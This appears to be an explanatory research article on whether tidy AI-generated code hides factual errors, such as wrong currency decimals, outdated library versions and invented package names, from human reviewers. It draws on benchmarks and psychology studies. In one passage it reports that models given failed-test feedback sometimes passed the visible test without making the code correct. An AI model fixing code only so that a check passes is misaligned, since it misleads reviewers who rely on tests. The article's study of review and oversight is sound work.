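# How well-formed output hides factual errors from human reviewers of AI-generated code

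## What a factual error in code is, and what a reviewer can see

In code review, a person other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it goes into use. Software companies and open-source projects rely on it to catch mistakes, keep code readable and spread knowledge of a program among colleagues. The author is now often an AI system, whose code tends to parse (obey the grammar of its programming language), follow the usual conventions of naming and layout, and read easily. It often comes with comments and passing tests. *Well-formed output* means code with these properties, whether or not it is right.

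Well-formed code can still contain a mistake about the world, such as the wrong library version or the wrong tax rate. Some writers on software suspect that tidy code makes such mistakes harder to catch because reviewers relax when they see it. That suspicion combines several different claims. There may also be a more mundane explanation, that nobody could have seen the mistake by reading the code, tidy or not. Separating these possibilities requires some detail about what reviewers have in front of them.

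### How a change reaches production

A code change usually begins with a request, for instance to accept payments in a new currency. A developer writes the code, or tells an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands) to write it. The developer then opens a pull request, which submits the proposed change for review before anyone merges it into the code base. The reviewer mostly looks at the diff, a listing of the lines that the change adds and removes, with a short description above it.

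Automated checks usually run before anyone reads the code closely. A parser rejects text that is not valid code, a linter looks for untidy or suspicious patterns, and a type checker confirms that each function gets the kind of value it expects, such as a whole number. Tests run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If everything passes, a green mark appears on the pull request. A person then reads the diff and accepts it or sends it back with comments for the author to revise and resubmit. Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, call each such pass a review round; a change may need one round or many. After acceptance, someone merges the change into the main code, and the next release takes it to production, where customers use it.

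This procedure is much lighter than the formal inspections that companies adopted in the 1970s, which involved expert panels and meetings. *Modern Code Review*, a case study at Google by Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, describes the light, tool-based form as the norm in both open-source and industrial projects.

The steps of a review stay the same when an AI wrote the code. A 2026 tutorial from Real Python, a site that teaches Python, recommends much the same routine for agents' code as for a teammate's, but warns that agents' code arrives faster and in bigger pieces, while most people begin to lose focus after about four hundred lines or an hour. Spinellis (2026) points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that people can rarely make a working change to a program they don't understand, so writing the change used to test the author's understanding. An agent's change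 can pass every automated check before anyone understands it, and the reviewer has no comparable test of their own understanding.

### Facts that live outside the code

An *embedded fact* is a value or name in code whose correctness depends on something outside the code. Many embedded facts are names in an API (application programming interface), the set of functions that one piece of software offers to others. Real Python gives the example of calling `read_toml()` on a file path. The name sounds right, but Python's `Path` class has no such method. A name can also be correct only in certain versions of the software. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) lists the example of using `torch.compile()` in a project with a version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, older than 2.0.

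Other embedded facts are numbers. Some come from physics, like the 273.15 that separates the Celsius and Kelvin scales, and some from law, like the rate of 1.95583 leva to the euro at which Bulgaria changed its currency in January 2026. A number's unit is also a fact, since a waiting time of 500 may mean seconds or milliseconds depending on the program that receives it. Some numbers are configuration values, which tell a program how to behave in a particular setting. *Supported currencies*, a documentation page from the payment company Stripe, lists a minimum charge of 0.50 US dollars but 175 Hungarian forints, and a programmer could not derive either number from the other.

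A mistaken belief about a default setting can be hard for a reviewer to catch. A default is the value a library uses when the code doesn't specify one, so a programmer who is wrong about it may write nothing, and the diff will contain no text for the reviewer to question.

Researchers who study language models' errors draw a similar boundary. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) uses a textbook definition of hallucination as a response unfaithful to the facts of the world. For code, those facts are the existing libraries, the APIs and the context the user supplied. A syntax error falls outside the definition because it breaks only the language's own rules. In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined six models' code for 230 Python tasks and sorted the errors into conflicts with the task's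 requirements, with factual knowledge (of the subject, the library or the API) and with the project's context (its environment, dependencies and other resources). Most wrong facts embedded in code would fall under factual knowledge or project context, though the fit is loose. For example, Zhang and colleagues file under requirements a case in which a model read a data file with the function `load` where the original programmers had used `safe_load`. A reviewer can see the danger there only by knowing what each function does.

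For a reviewer, a more useful division is between errors that can be found by reasoning and errors that can't. Real Python's tutorial contains a function that should average each run of neighbouring numbers in a list. Given four numbers to average two at a time, it should return three averages, but it returns two. Anyone who knows what the function is for can find that mistake by working through the example by hand. But to tell whether the constant in a temperature function should be 273.15 or 273.51, the reviewer has to know the answer already or look it up.

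Software can do some of this looking up. The type checker mypy flags the call to `read_toml()` because it has a local description of the `Path` class, and *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) presents a tool that consults API documentation to catch classes, constants and methods invented by a model. Such tools can check whether a name exists, but they do little to catch a wrong number in a table, because the wrong value is also valid code.

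### A worked example: the Kuwaiti dinar

Payment services commonly take an amount as a whole number of the currency's smallest unit, its minor unit. To charge 10.99 US dollars through Stripe, a program sends 1099. The program therefore has to know how many decimal places each currency has. ISO 4217, the international standard for currency codes, gives the dollar two, the yen none and the Kuwaiti dinar three; as the Central Bank of Kuwait explains, a dinar consists of one thousand fils. Suppose that an AI agent writes this:

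```python
from decimal import Decimal

DECIMAL_PLACES: dict[str, int] = {"USD": 2, "JPY": 0, "KWD": 2}

def to_minor_units(amount: Decimal, currency: str) -> int:
    """Convert an amount to the currency's smallest unit."""
    return int(amount * 10 ** DECIMAL_PLACES[currency])

def test_kuwaiti_dinar() -> None:
    assert to_minor_units(Decimal("12.34"), "KWD") == 1234
```

The function multiplies the amount by ten to the power of the number of decimal places. For 12.34 dinars, it computes 12.34 × 10² = 1,234, but the correct calculation is 12.34 × 10³ = 12,340.

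The parser accepts the file because `"KWD": 2` is a valid table entry. The type checker accepts it because the table is declared to hold whole numbers, and 2 is one. The test passes because its author, whether a person or the same agent, took the two decimal places from the table and used them to calculate the expected answer, 1,234. This is a *circular test*, one whose expected answer rests on the same wrong fact as the code. It also does harm, because it would fail if somebody later corrected the table.

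A service that counts the dinar in fils now receives 1,234 and charges 1.234 dinars, a tenth of the price. That is a valid amount, so it wouldn't trigger an error. Adyen, another payment company, lists the dinar with three decimals in its *Currency codes* documentation, so the same undercharge would happen there.

Shops have run into this error. In July 2021, before coding agents were in use, the WordPress user motasemabudahab reported that a payment plugin sent 13 Jordanian dinars, another three-decimal currency, as 1300 instead of 13000, and that the customer paid 1.3 dinars. The same user had tried UAE dirhams, Saudi riyals and British pounds, and all of them worked, so a spot check can miss a bug like this. Two years later, *stripe charges wrong amount for KWD currency* (faizanA-4, 2023) described Kuwaiti customers who paid a tenth of the correct amount. The first reply from the support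 desk suggested checking the rounding rules.

Tazapay's *Decimal Currencies*, from a third payment company, asks for two decimals in every currency, including the Kuwaiti dinar. A program that talks to Tazapay should therefore send 1,234, and sending 12,340 would overcharge the customer tenfold. Even the official list can mislead a careful reviewer, since ISO 4217 gives the Icelandic króna no decimals while Adyen and Stripe both require two. The list also changes. The Bulgarian lev moved to the list of historical currencies on 1 January 2026, according to *Your Source for Financial Data Standards*, a page from SIX, the Swiss firm that maintains the list. Whether the code above is right therefore depends on who receives the number and when, and the diff doesn't show either.

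### What ordinary code review finds

Research from before AI-generated code already gave reason to doubt that reviewers would catch factual errors. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) reported on interviews, surveys and review comments at Microsoft. Developers most often named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. But of 570 review comments classified in the study, 165 (29%) proposed improvements such as more readable code or the removal of unused lines, and only 78 (14%) concerned defects. Most of the defects were simple, such as an overlooked corner case, a slip in the order of operations, or a wrong value for a common configuration setting. The wrong configuration values show that reviewers do sometimes catch errors in embedded facts, presumably because they know the common values by heart.

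Beller and colleagues studied the changes developers made to code under review, whereas earlier work had looked only at reviewers' comments. They classified more than 1,400 changes in two open-source projects, a toolkit for monitoring software quality and a simulator of molecular motion. About 75% of the changes concerned maintainability, meaning how easily people can read and extend the code, and about 25% altered what the program did. The maintainability share ranged from 69% to 81% across their three samples. Rewritten code comments alone made up a fifth of all changes. The researchers counted changes that fitted both categories as functional, so 25% is, if anything, an overestimate. Later citations of the figure vary slightly. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, give the functional share as 15%, but *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*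 (2026) still puts the maintainability share of review comments at roughly 75%.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) offers a reason for the imbalance. A reviewer can often comment on naming or readability from the diff alone, but finding a functional defect requires understanding the whole change and how the program behaves. To check a fact embedded in the code, the reviewer has to look even further, to a standard, manual or contract that may not be in the code base.

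These proportions describe only what reviewers found. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so a 25% share of functional changes could mean that reviewers found nearly every functional defect or hardly any. To measure how many defects reviewers miss, researchers need *seeded errors*, which are mistakes they put into the material on purpose.

### Three claims and a rival explanation

The worry about good looks contains three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

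- **Ratings.** People judge well-formed code to be more correct than untidy code with the same content.
- **Scrutiny.** People put less effort into checking it. Researchers measure this effort by time, by comments, by look-ups or by gaze. Khojah and colleagues, for example, record how long a reader's eyes rest on a piece of code and how far they jump between rests, shorter jumps being a sign of closer reading.
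- **Misses.** People find fewer of the wrong facts in it.

A good impression of the code can lead to a quick review, and a quick review to a missed error, but neither step is certain. A reviewer may think well of some code and still check it thoroughly, perhaps because the team's rules require it. A short review may also catch as much as a longer one, if the reviewer would have spent the extra minutes rereading the line with `"KWD": 2` in it. More time on that line helps only if the reviewer opens the documentation.

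Two psychological mechanisms could explain how well-formed code hides factual errors from reviewers. One is processing fluency, the ease of reading that people can mistake for a sign of truth. The other is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Spinellis cites automation bias and the fluency of the models' code, and adds that people overrate their own understanding of how things work. But his argument is a conjecture about reviewers, because the participants in the experiments behind it either explained devices such as can openers and sewing machines or used automation in other fields.

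The rival explanation is that reviewers miss wrong facts because nothing in the code shows that they are wrong, however polished or rough it looks. The dinar error would have gone unnoticed just as easily in a badly indented file with no comments or tests. If this explanation is complete, making AI output look rougher or warning reviewers not to trust polish would not help them catch wrong facts, and the remedy would be to give them the right reference.

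An experiment could tell the two explanations apart. Researchers would prepare a tidy and an untidy version of the same program and randomly assign reviewers to one or the other. Both versions would contain the same wrong decimal count for the dinar and an error that reviewers can find by reasoning alone, like the missing average. Half of the reviewers in each group would also get the payment service's currency table next to the code. If looks matter, reviewers with the tidy version should consult outside sources and find the dinar error less often. If the rival explanation is sufficient, the two groups should find the dinar error equally often, both should find the missing average more easily, and the table should help both to the same degree.

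The untidy code must still be readable, or confusion will make reviewers miss errors they would have caught in tidy code. A more likely problem is that almost nobody finds the dinar error in either version. Equal detection rates near zero would be weak evidence for the rival explanation, because tidiness could hardly lower detection any further. This is partly why the experiment includes reviewers who have the table. They can find the error by checking the table, so tidiness could measurably change how many of them do. Both explanations may also be true, with reviewers rarely looking up facts for any code and doing so even less often for code that looks finished.

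### Counting misses

Three easily confused rates recur in the experiments. The *detection rate* is the share of errors that reviewers find. The *false approval rate*, which some papers call the human false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject. The counts below are invented. In each column, reviewers judge 100 changes, 40 of which contain one wrong fact each.

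| | Tidy version | Untidy version |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes with a wrong fact** | **40** | **40** |
| Approved | 26 | 16 |
| Rejected, and the reviewer names the wrong fact | 10 | 10 |
| Rejected for some other reason | 4 | 14 |
| **Changes with no error** | **60** | **60** |
| Approved | 54 | 39 |
| Rejected | 6 | 21 |
| **Detection rate** | 10/40 = 25% | 10/40 = 25% |
| **False approval rate** | 26/40 = 65% | 16/40 = 40% |
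| **False alarm rate** | 6/60 = 10% | 21/60 = 35% |

The reviewers approved 65% of the wrong changes in tidy form and 40% in untidy form, but they named the wrong fact equally often in both. They were more willing to reject untidy code, including good code. Someone who counted only the false approvals would therefore wrongly conclude that tidiness had greatly impaired the reviewers' judgement. The ten extra rejections would still have kept ten wrong changes out of production temporarily, but the wrong fact would still be there when the author resubmitted neater code.

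## How often AI-generated code gets versions, constants and settings wrong

The number of factual errors that escape review depends first on how many the code contains. Most of the available counts come from benchmarks in which a model writes code and a program checks the result against a package registry, a library's history or a set of tests. These benchmarks count errors in what the model writes, but reviewers probably see fewer, because an agent that installs its packages and runs its code will hit some of the errors and can fix them before anyone opens the pull request.

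### Why outdated facts come out in good form

A language model learns to write code from programs and documentation that mix many versions of the same library and stop at a date called the knowledge cutoff. The model can produce an outdated call if a library changed after that date, or if it changed earlier but examples of the old usage still far outnumber examples of the new. Such a call used to be correct and is written just as competent programmers once wrote it.

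Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, give an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts. The task specified seaborn 0.13.0 and asked for a plot with its bandwidth (the amount of smoothing) scaled to 1.5. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote a call like the first line below, but version 0.13.0 calls for something like the second:

```python
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw=1.5)
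sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
```

Both lines are valid Python and equally tidy.

The mix of library versions in a model's training data seems to matter more than its training cutoff. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 1,000 Stack Overflow programming questions and write a version number next to each imported library. Depending on the model, the median version was 9 to 31 months older than the cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cutoff, January 2026 (a date the researchers got by asking the model), but also the longest lag, with a median version from June 2023. The models also converged on the same few releases. For `requests`, a popular library for fetching web pages, three quarters of the version numbers were 2.31.0. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to versions released years before the cutoff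 appearing in far more documentation and project files than recent ones.

In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested more directly how changes to a library affect models' accuracy. They traced the functions of three scientific Python libraries through 29 versions and separated those that stayed the same from those that appeared, disappeared or changed. The models had to fill in a missing call in real code, identify a function from its description, or list a function's parameters from memory. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on the stable functions and 86.1 on the changing ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3 and 82.4. Stating the required version in the prompt didn't help. Including a description of the needed function, with its name removed, raised accuracy on the missing calls by 10 to 20 points.

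When the models in this experiment chose a wrong function, they often chose a real one from the same library. When they listed parameters from memory, about 6% to 14% of the answers were right for some other version. Cipollone and colleagues gave the models no tools, but they argue that the result matters for agents too. An agent, they say, looks something up only when it has a sign that its knowledge is incomplete, and an old call that still runs gives no such sign. That is plausible, though they did not test it on agents.

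### Calls written for the wrong version

Older studies found much higher error rates. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, a 2024 study of code completion, measured how often models called deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers advise against using and usually plan to remove. It found that 25% to 38% of the relevant calls across eight Python libraries were to deprecated functions, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

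A year later, Misra and colleagues wrote 328 problems about documented changes in 26 Python libraries. Each problem named the version to use, and hidden tests checked the answer. The largest commercial models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly solved between 48% and 51%. Every problem involves a change that breaks old code, so everyday code would fail for this reason less often. The benchmark also has no human score. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, and the gap of six or seven points that Cipollone and colleagues found suggests version knowledge has improved, although the two benchmarks are too different to compare directly.

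The measured error rate also depends on how researchers check for errors. VersiCode, an earlier benchmark, compared the model's text with an expected answer, which can penalise a correct solution written another way. The first *GitChameleon* (2024), with 116 problems, ran the code instead, but code with deprecated calls can still pass. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scored its models twice, first counting deprecated calls as correct, as a test of the program's output alone would, and then counting them as errors. On tasks that involved moving code between versions, one adapted model passed 74.39% of the time under the first rule and about 45% under the second.

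Documentation and test runs both help models, but neither eliminates errors. In Misra and colleagues' experiments, retrieving relevant documentation raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 48.5% to 58.5%. Showing Gemini 2.0 Flash the error from a failed test and letting it try again raised its rate from 44.2% to 70.4%. However, the models improved more on the visible test than on the hidden ones, so some repairs passed the visible test without making the code correct.

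Ashik and colleagues gave 11 models, mostly small or older ones, information about 270 library changes that were too recent for most of the models to have learned. 42.55% of the examples ran in the new version when the models got only a short description of the change, and 66.36% ran when they got full documentation. Both figures exclude answers that ignored the change, so the success rate over all answers was lower.

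### Invented packages

Programmers install packages of other people's code by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist there. Spracklen and colleagues measured this in 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the package references from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented.

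Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. A package name counted as invented only if two separate checks of the live registry failed to find it, in two rounds at least twelve hours apart, or if someone had registered it after the model wrote it. Invented names made up between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4 mini) of package mentions, and 2.15% to 3.39% of answers contained at least one. The best model was therefore no better than the best of 2024, which had a rate of 3.59%, but DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the group, was now level with the commercial ones.

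These rates replace higher ones that Churilov published earlier. The main mistake in the old count was treating a library's import name as its package name. Python programmers, for instance, install `pillow` but import `PIL`. Correcting this and several smaller problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Even a researcher with registry data can misjudge whether a package name is right.

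All five models invented the same 104 names, and 54 of these differed by one character from the name of a registered package, which is easy to overlook in a diff. But an invented name normally causes an error when someone tries to install it, so it should seldom remain in a change that the author has run, unless someone else has registered the name in the meantime. Churilov found that this had happened to 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware.

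*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer. Across 300 prompts, 76% of runs produced no suspicious package name. Half of the names flagged in the other runs belonged to real PyPI packages that were low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Checking that the package exists, or installing it as a test, would not have caught these. A classifier flagged them based on their names and registry data, so they are suspected rather than proven errors.

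### Version numbers and settings

A model can also name a real package but give a version that was never released. Wang and colleagues found that 2,998 of 26,691 library references (11.23%) had this fault or, in a small number of cases, a wrong package name. For example, the models repeatedly specified version 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, an image-processing package whose releases have four-part numbers such as 4.8.0.74. The researchers told the models to write a version beside every import, which probably inflated the count. In ordinary lists of required packages, GPT-5.4, one of the same models, gave a version for only 6.45% of packages. Wang and colleagues also cite an industry analysis that classed 27.76% of 36,870 suggested upgrades as hallucinations, but this figure is tentative until someone reproduces it on open data.

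Versions that do exist are harder for a reviewer to question. Depending on the model, 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks included a version with a publicly known security flaw. These figures overstate the ordinary risk because the researchers chose only libraries with at least one recorded flaw. Telling the models to avoid vulnerable versions made almost no difference. Giving them a list of suitable version numbers lowered the range to 10.9% to 27.6%.

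Agents can do such lookups themselves, and *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often they do. The study gave 60 programming tasks to two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and repeated each task three times. No task mentioned a package or version. Among the runs that used the expected package, Claude wrote an outdated version in 42 of 146 (29%) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39%). A version counted as outdated if the project would not get the latest release.

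These averages combine very different results. For packages from npm and PyPI, neither agent wrote a single outdated version, mostly because they used installation commands that fetch the latest release from the registry. For GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated checks on code, both agents wrote outdated versions in all 30 runs. No standard command fills in the version numbers in its workflow file. Both agents wrote `actions/checkout@v4`, for example, when the latest release was 7.0.1. Without GitHub Actions, the average rates fall to 10% for Claude and 22% for DeepSeek. A program that blocked outdated versions and gave the agent the latest version number corrected more than nine in ten of the runs with outdated versions.

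Not every outdated version is a mistake. The agents sometimes chose an older release because another package needed it, and `v4` may still work perfectly well. In one of the stranger cases, DeepSeek's agent looked up a database connector, found that the latest release was 26.7.0 and still wrote 9.7.0, "for predictability".

Infrastructure files are configuration files that describe the servers, networks and permissions a program needs. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) analysed errors across 458 tasks in Terraform, a widely used language for such files. It sorted the errors by the validation stage at which they appeared and by the kind of failure. This classification works well for settings that some stage rejects, but not for values that are valid but wrong, such as keeping backups for 3 days when company policy requires 30.

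Errors in constants are also hard to count. Researchers can count wrong package names and versions by the thousand because they can check each one automatically against a registry. Somebody counting errors such as giving the Kuwaiti dinar two decimal places would have to find the right source for each number and decide whether it applies. None of the studies of versions and packages described here attempted this, so their error rates can't be applied to constants.

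### AI-written and human-written code

*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of how often AI agents and people get a fact embedded in code wrong. It examined pull requests in 2,807 popular projects and checked whether each package version they added or updated had a security flaw that was already public. Agents chose such a version in 924 of 37,574 cases (2.46%) and people in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%). For 87% of the agents' bad choices, a fixed version was already available.

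The difference doesn't show that agents are worse at the same job, because Singla and colleagues could not match the tasks. Their totals suggest that the tasks differed a great deal: the human pull requests added or updated about six packages each, and the agents' about one. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that just 1.3% of agents' pull requests introduced a new library, generally with good versioning practice. That is hard to reconcile with Singla and colleagues' count of roughly 24,000 packages added in 33,596 agent pull requests. Perhaps a few pull requests contain most of the additions, or the two studies define an addition differently.

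Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, matched the tasks much better. They took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C and had models write new versions from the functions' descriptions. The models' functions were about half as long and more uniform in style. Programs that search code for suspicious patterns found different kinds of defects in the two groups. They found more repetitive slips, such as unused parameters, in the AI code. However, this kind of analysis would miss the error in the currency table, as the type checker did.

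Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, compared 955 files attributed to AI with 955 human files, looking for code that conceals its own failures, for instance by reporting success after a save has failed. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, and the human files 0.242. Parris says the tool does not check factual accuracy. Such code could still make a wrong fact harder to notice, since it may keep running silently where other code would stop with an error.

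Of these comparisons, only Singla and colleagues' isolates errors in embedded facts, and it covers only one type of fact. The wider literature has the same gap. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviews 24 studies and groups their measures under headings such as functional correctness, security, reliability and efficiency, with no separate heading for factual errors. A study that counts failed tests as functional errors may well include many caused by wrong facts, but its total doesn't show how many.

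### From errors written to errors that escape

The number of errors that reach production depends on three quantities:

**escaped errors per 100 changes = errors per 100 changes × share that tests miss × share of the remainder that reviewers miss**

The table below is purely illustrative, and every rate in it is invented.

| Kind of error | Errors per 100 changes | Tests miss | Reviewers miss | Errors that escape |
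|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package | 3 | 5% | 60% | 0.09 |
| Call for the wrong version | 4 | 50% | 70% | 1.40 |
| Wrong constant or setting | 1 | 90% | 80% | 0.72 |
| **Total** | **8** | | | **2.21** |

In this example, models invent packages three times as often as they get constants wrong, but eight times as many wrong constants as invented packages go undetected. Errors that are easy for researchers to count are often easy for machines to catch too, so the best-documented error rates may be a poor guide to which errors go undetected.

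The reviewers' miss rate must be measured on errors that have already passed the tests. Reviewers may miss fewer errors in a mixed set because it includes some that would have crashed the program anyway, and using the miss rate from that set would make the result too low.

Under this calculation, tidy formatting can also do only limited harm. If it raised the reviewers' miss rate for wrong constants from 80% to 90%, the number that escape review would rise from 0.72 to 0.81 per 100 changes.

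## Psychology experiments on fluent text, tidy documents and missed errors

Tidy formatting can let more factual errors into production only if it makes reviewers miss more of them. Psychologists were studying a general form of this question long before language models wrote code, using trivia questions, charts, spreadsheets and pictures of aircraft. Most measured how much people believed or trusted what they saw, while fewer counted the errors people missed.

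### Why a reviewer might trust code that looks right

People notice processing fluency, the ease of reading or understanding something, but they often can't tell where it comes from. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists sources such as print contrast, legible handwriting and a speaker's familiar accent, none of which makes a message true. Yet ease is often informative. Familiar material is easier to process than new material, so someone who recognises a name without effort can reasonably guess that they have met it before. Schwarz (2018) describes ease as a substitute for more demanding analysis. It is a poor substitute when the ease comes from something irrelevant, such as good typography.

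Code that is easy to read can also mislead reviewers about their own understanding. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis gives the example of a reviewer who finds a change easy to read and infers that they will probably understand it. When the code contains an embedded fact, the reviewer may be right about that and still approve an error, because they can understand `"KWD": 2` without knowing whether the number should be 3.

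In the heuristic-systematic model, which the psychologist Shelly Chaiken introduced in 1980, people judge a message either by working through its content or, with less effort, by applying a quick rule such as "experts are usually right". A code reviewer's rule might be that careful people write neat code. In the later version of the model, people keep checking until they are as confident as they want to be. A neat layout gives reviewers more confidence at the start, so they may stop sooner. High stakes make them want more confidence, so they check for longer. Alarcon and colleagues have applied the model to programmers reading code.

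Automation bias depends on whether a person or a machine produced the work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong output, as when a reviewer approves the wrong number of decimal places for the dinar. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a reviewer overlooks a missing currency that the agent never mentioned.

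These mechanisms can work together, but they make different predictions:

| Mechanism | Why the reviewer trusts the code | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Processing fluency | It is easy to read | Code that is harder to read gets lower ratings, whoever wrote it |
| Heuristic-systematic model | Quick cues have made the reviewer confident enough | Higher stakes or a suspicious cue lead to more checking |
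| Automation bias | A machine produced it | The same code gets less checking with an AI label than with a human one, tidy or not |

All three concern belief and effort, and none implies that a reviewer who does check will find the error.

### Untidiness as a lost warning

A reviewer could also miss errors without being biased. Spinellis lists many ways in which human programmers err, including slips, overload and overconfidence, and argues that another person can often detect the resulting faults by thinking differently. A language model, by contrast, writes code that looks plausible even when it is faulty. One could then argue that reviewers used to be able to treat untidy code as a sign of mistakes, and that AI-generated code lacks this sign.

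Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 human-written changes contain a fault. Hurried or confused programmers tend to leave a mess, so 60% of the faulty changes are untidy, compared with 20% of the sound ones. Suppose also that an AI system introduces faults just as often but always writes tidy code.

| Per 100 changes | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human code, untidy | 12 | 16 | 12/28 = 43% |
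| Human code, tidy | 8 | 64 | 8/72 = 11% |
| AI code, always tidy | 20 | 80 | 20/100 = 20% |

Tidy human code is faulty 11% of the time. A reviewer who has learned this from experience and applies it to the AI system's code will underestimate that code's 20% fault rate by almost half. If the reviewer wants to be 85% sure that a change is sound before approving it, they can approve tidy human code on appearance alone, because 89% of it is sound. Only 80% of the AI system's code is sound, so a reviewer who approves it the same way will stop checking too early.

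Telling reviewers the true fault rate would correct their estimate, but it would not replace the clue that untidiness gave them about which changes to check. A reviewer with time to check 28 human-written changes thoroughly could pick the untidy ones, which contain 12 of the 20 faults. If all the changes look alike, 28 chosen at random will contain five or six faults on average, and the reviewer would have to check 60 to cover 12.

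The argument holds only if untidy code is more likely to contain this kind of error. That seems likely for errors caused by haste or confusion. It is less obvious for factual errors, since a careful programmer who believes that every currency has two decimal places will write neat code based on that belief. If untidiness were equally common in faulty and sound human changes, tidy human code would also be faulty 20% of the time, and untidiness would not help reviewers find errors. The result also depends on the AI system's error rate. If only 11% of its changes were faulty, reviewers who judged them by their experience with tidy human code would happen to estimate the risk correctly.

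The lost-signal argument also predicts that reviewers will rely on tidiness most if they have spent years with code in which it was a sign of correctness, and that they will stop relying on it if they regularly learn which tidy changes were wrong. Wrong constants are often discovered months later, if at all, so reviewers may be slow to learn this.

### Legible statements and trusted charts

In the classic experiment on legibility and truth, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background, and asked whether each statement was true. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as expected from guessing, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often than that. The colours had no bearing on whether the statements were true, so ease of reading must have influenced the answers.

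Ease of reading also affects how long people expect a task to take. In an experiment described in *If it's easy to read, it's easy to do* (Song and Schwarz, 2010), people who read exercise instructions in a plain font expected the exercise to take about 8 minutes, while those who read them in a font that imitated brush strokes expected about 15. A reviewer might similarly assume that tidy code needs little checking, although the participants in this experiment were not checking for errors.

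Reber and Schwarz's participants had to answer from what they knew, and many presumably knew nothing about Osorno. A code reviewer can look up the dinar, but one who doesn't is in much the same position, judging a plausible statement with no relevant knowledge and a feeling of ease. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people rate well-formed material as more correct, at least when they are guessing. It can't show whether legibility makes people less likely to look something up, because the participants couldn't look anything up.

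In *Using Processing Fluency as a Metric of Trust in Scatterplot Visualizations*, Elhamdadi, Padilla and Xiong (2022) made charts harder to read through changes such as blurring the points, making them transparent and adding gridlines. In the first experiment, 612 people estimated what share of the points fell within a given range. They did slightly worse with the obscured charts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), and they did not report significantly more effort. To measure trust, a second experiment had people divide an investment between two invented companies, one with a clear chart and one with an obscured chart. They tended to invest less in the company with the obscured chart and rated it as less trustworthy.

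Elhamdadi and colleagues take this as support for the link between fluency and trust. However, their first experiment had not clearly established that the obscured charts were harder to use. Investors may have thought that a company with a blurry chart was careless or had something to hide. The chart's appearance would then have affected trust through a rule about what sloppy work means, as in the heuristic-systematic model, rather than through ease of reading. The same ambiguity arises with untidy code, which is both harder to read and a possible sign of a careless author.

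### The Moses illusion

The Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson described in 1981, is a fairly close counterpart to a wrong fact in well-formed code. If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark, the usual answer is "two", although nearly everyone who gives it knows that the story is about Noah. Many participants missed the mistake even though Erickson and Mattson had warned them that some questions might contain one. Code reviewers are in a similar situation, since they also know that there may be errors.

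The wrong name has to resemble the right one for people to miss it. They readily notice the error in a question about Nixon's Ark, but often miss it when the question names Moses instead of Noah, because both are Old Testament figures. Reder and Kusbit (1991) concluded that people read the name and remember the story correctly, but don't compare the two closely enough. Reviewers may miss some errors in AI-generated code for the same reason, such as the invented package names Churilov found that differ from real ones by one character.

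The Moses illusion requires people to have the right answer in memory. The equivalent in code review is a reviewer who knows that the Celsius and Kelvin scales differ by 273.15 but doesn't notice that the code uses 273.51. Experiments on the illusion can therefore help explain only how reviewers miss errors in facts they know.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tested whether ease of reading contributes to the Moses illusion. When the Moses question was printed in an easy font, 88% of participants failed to notice the problem, compared with 53% when the font was difficult. The font had a large, direct effect on missed errors, though the samples were small.

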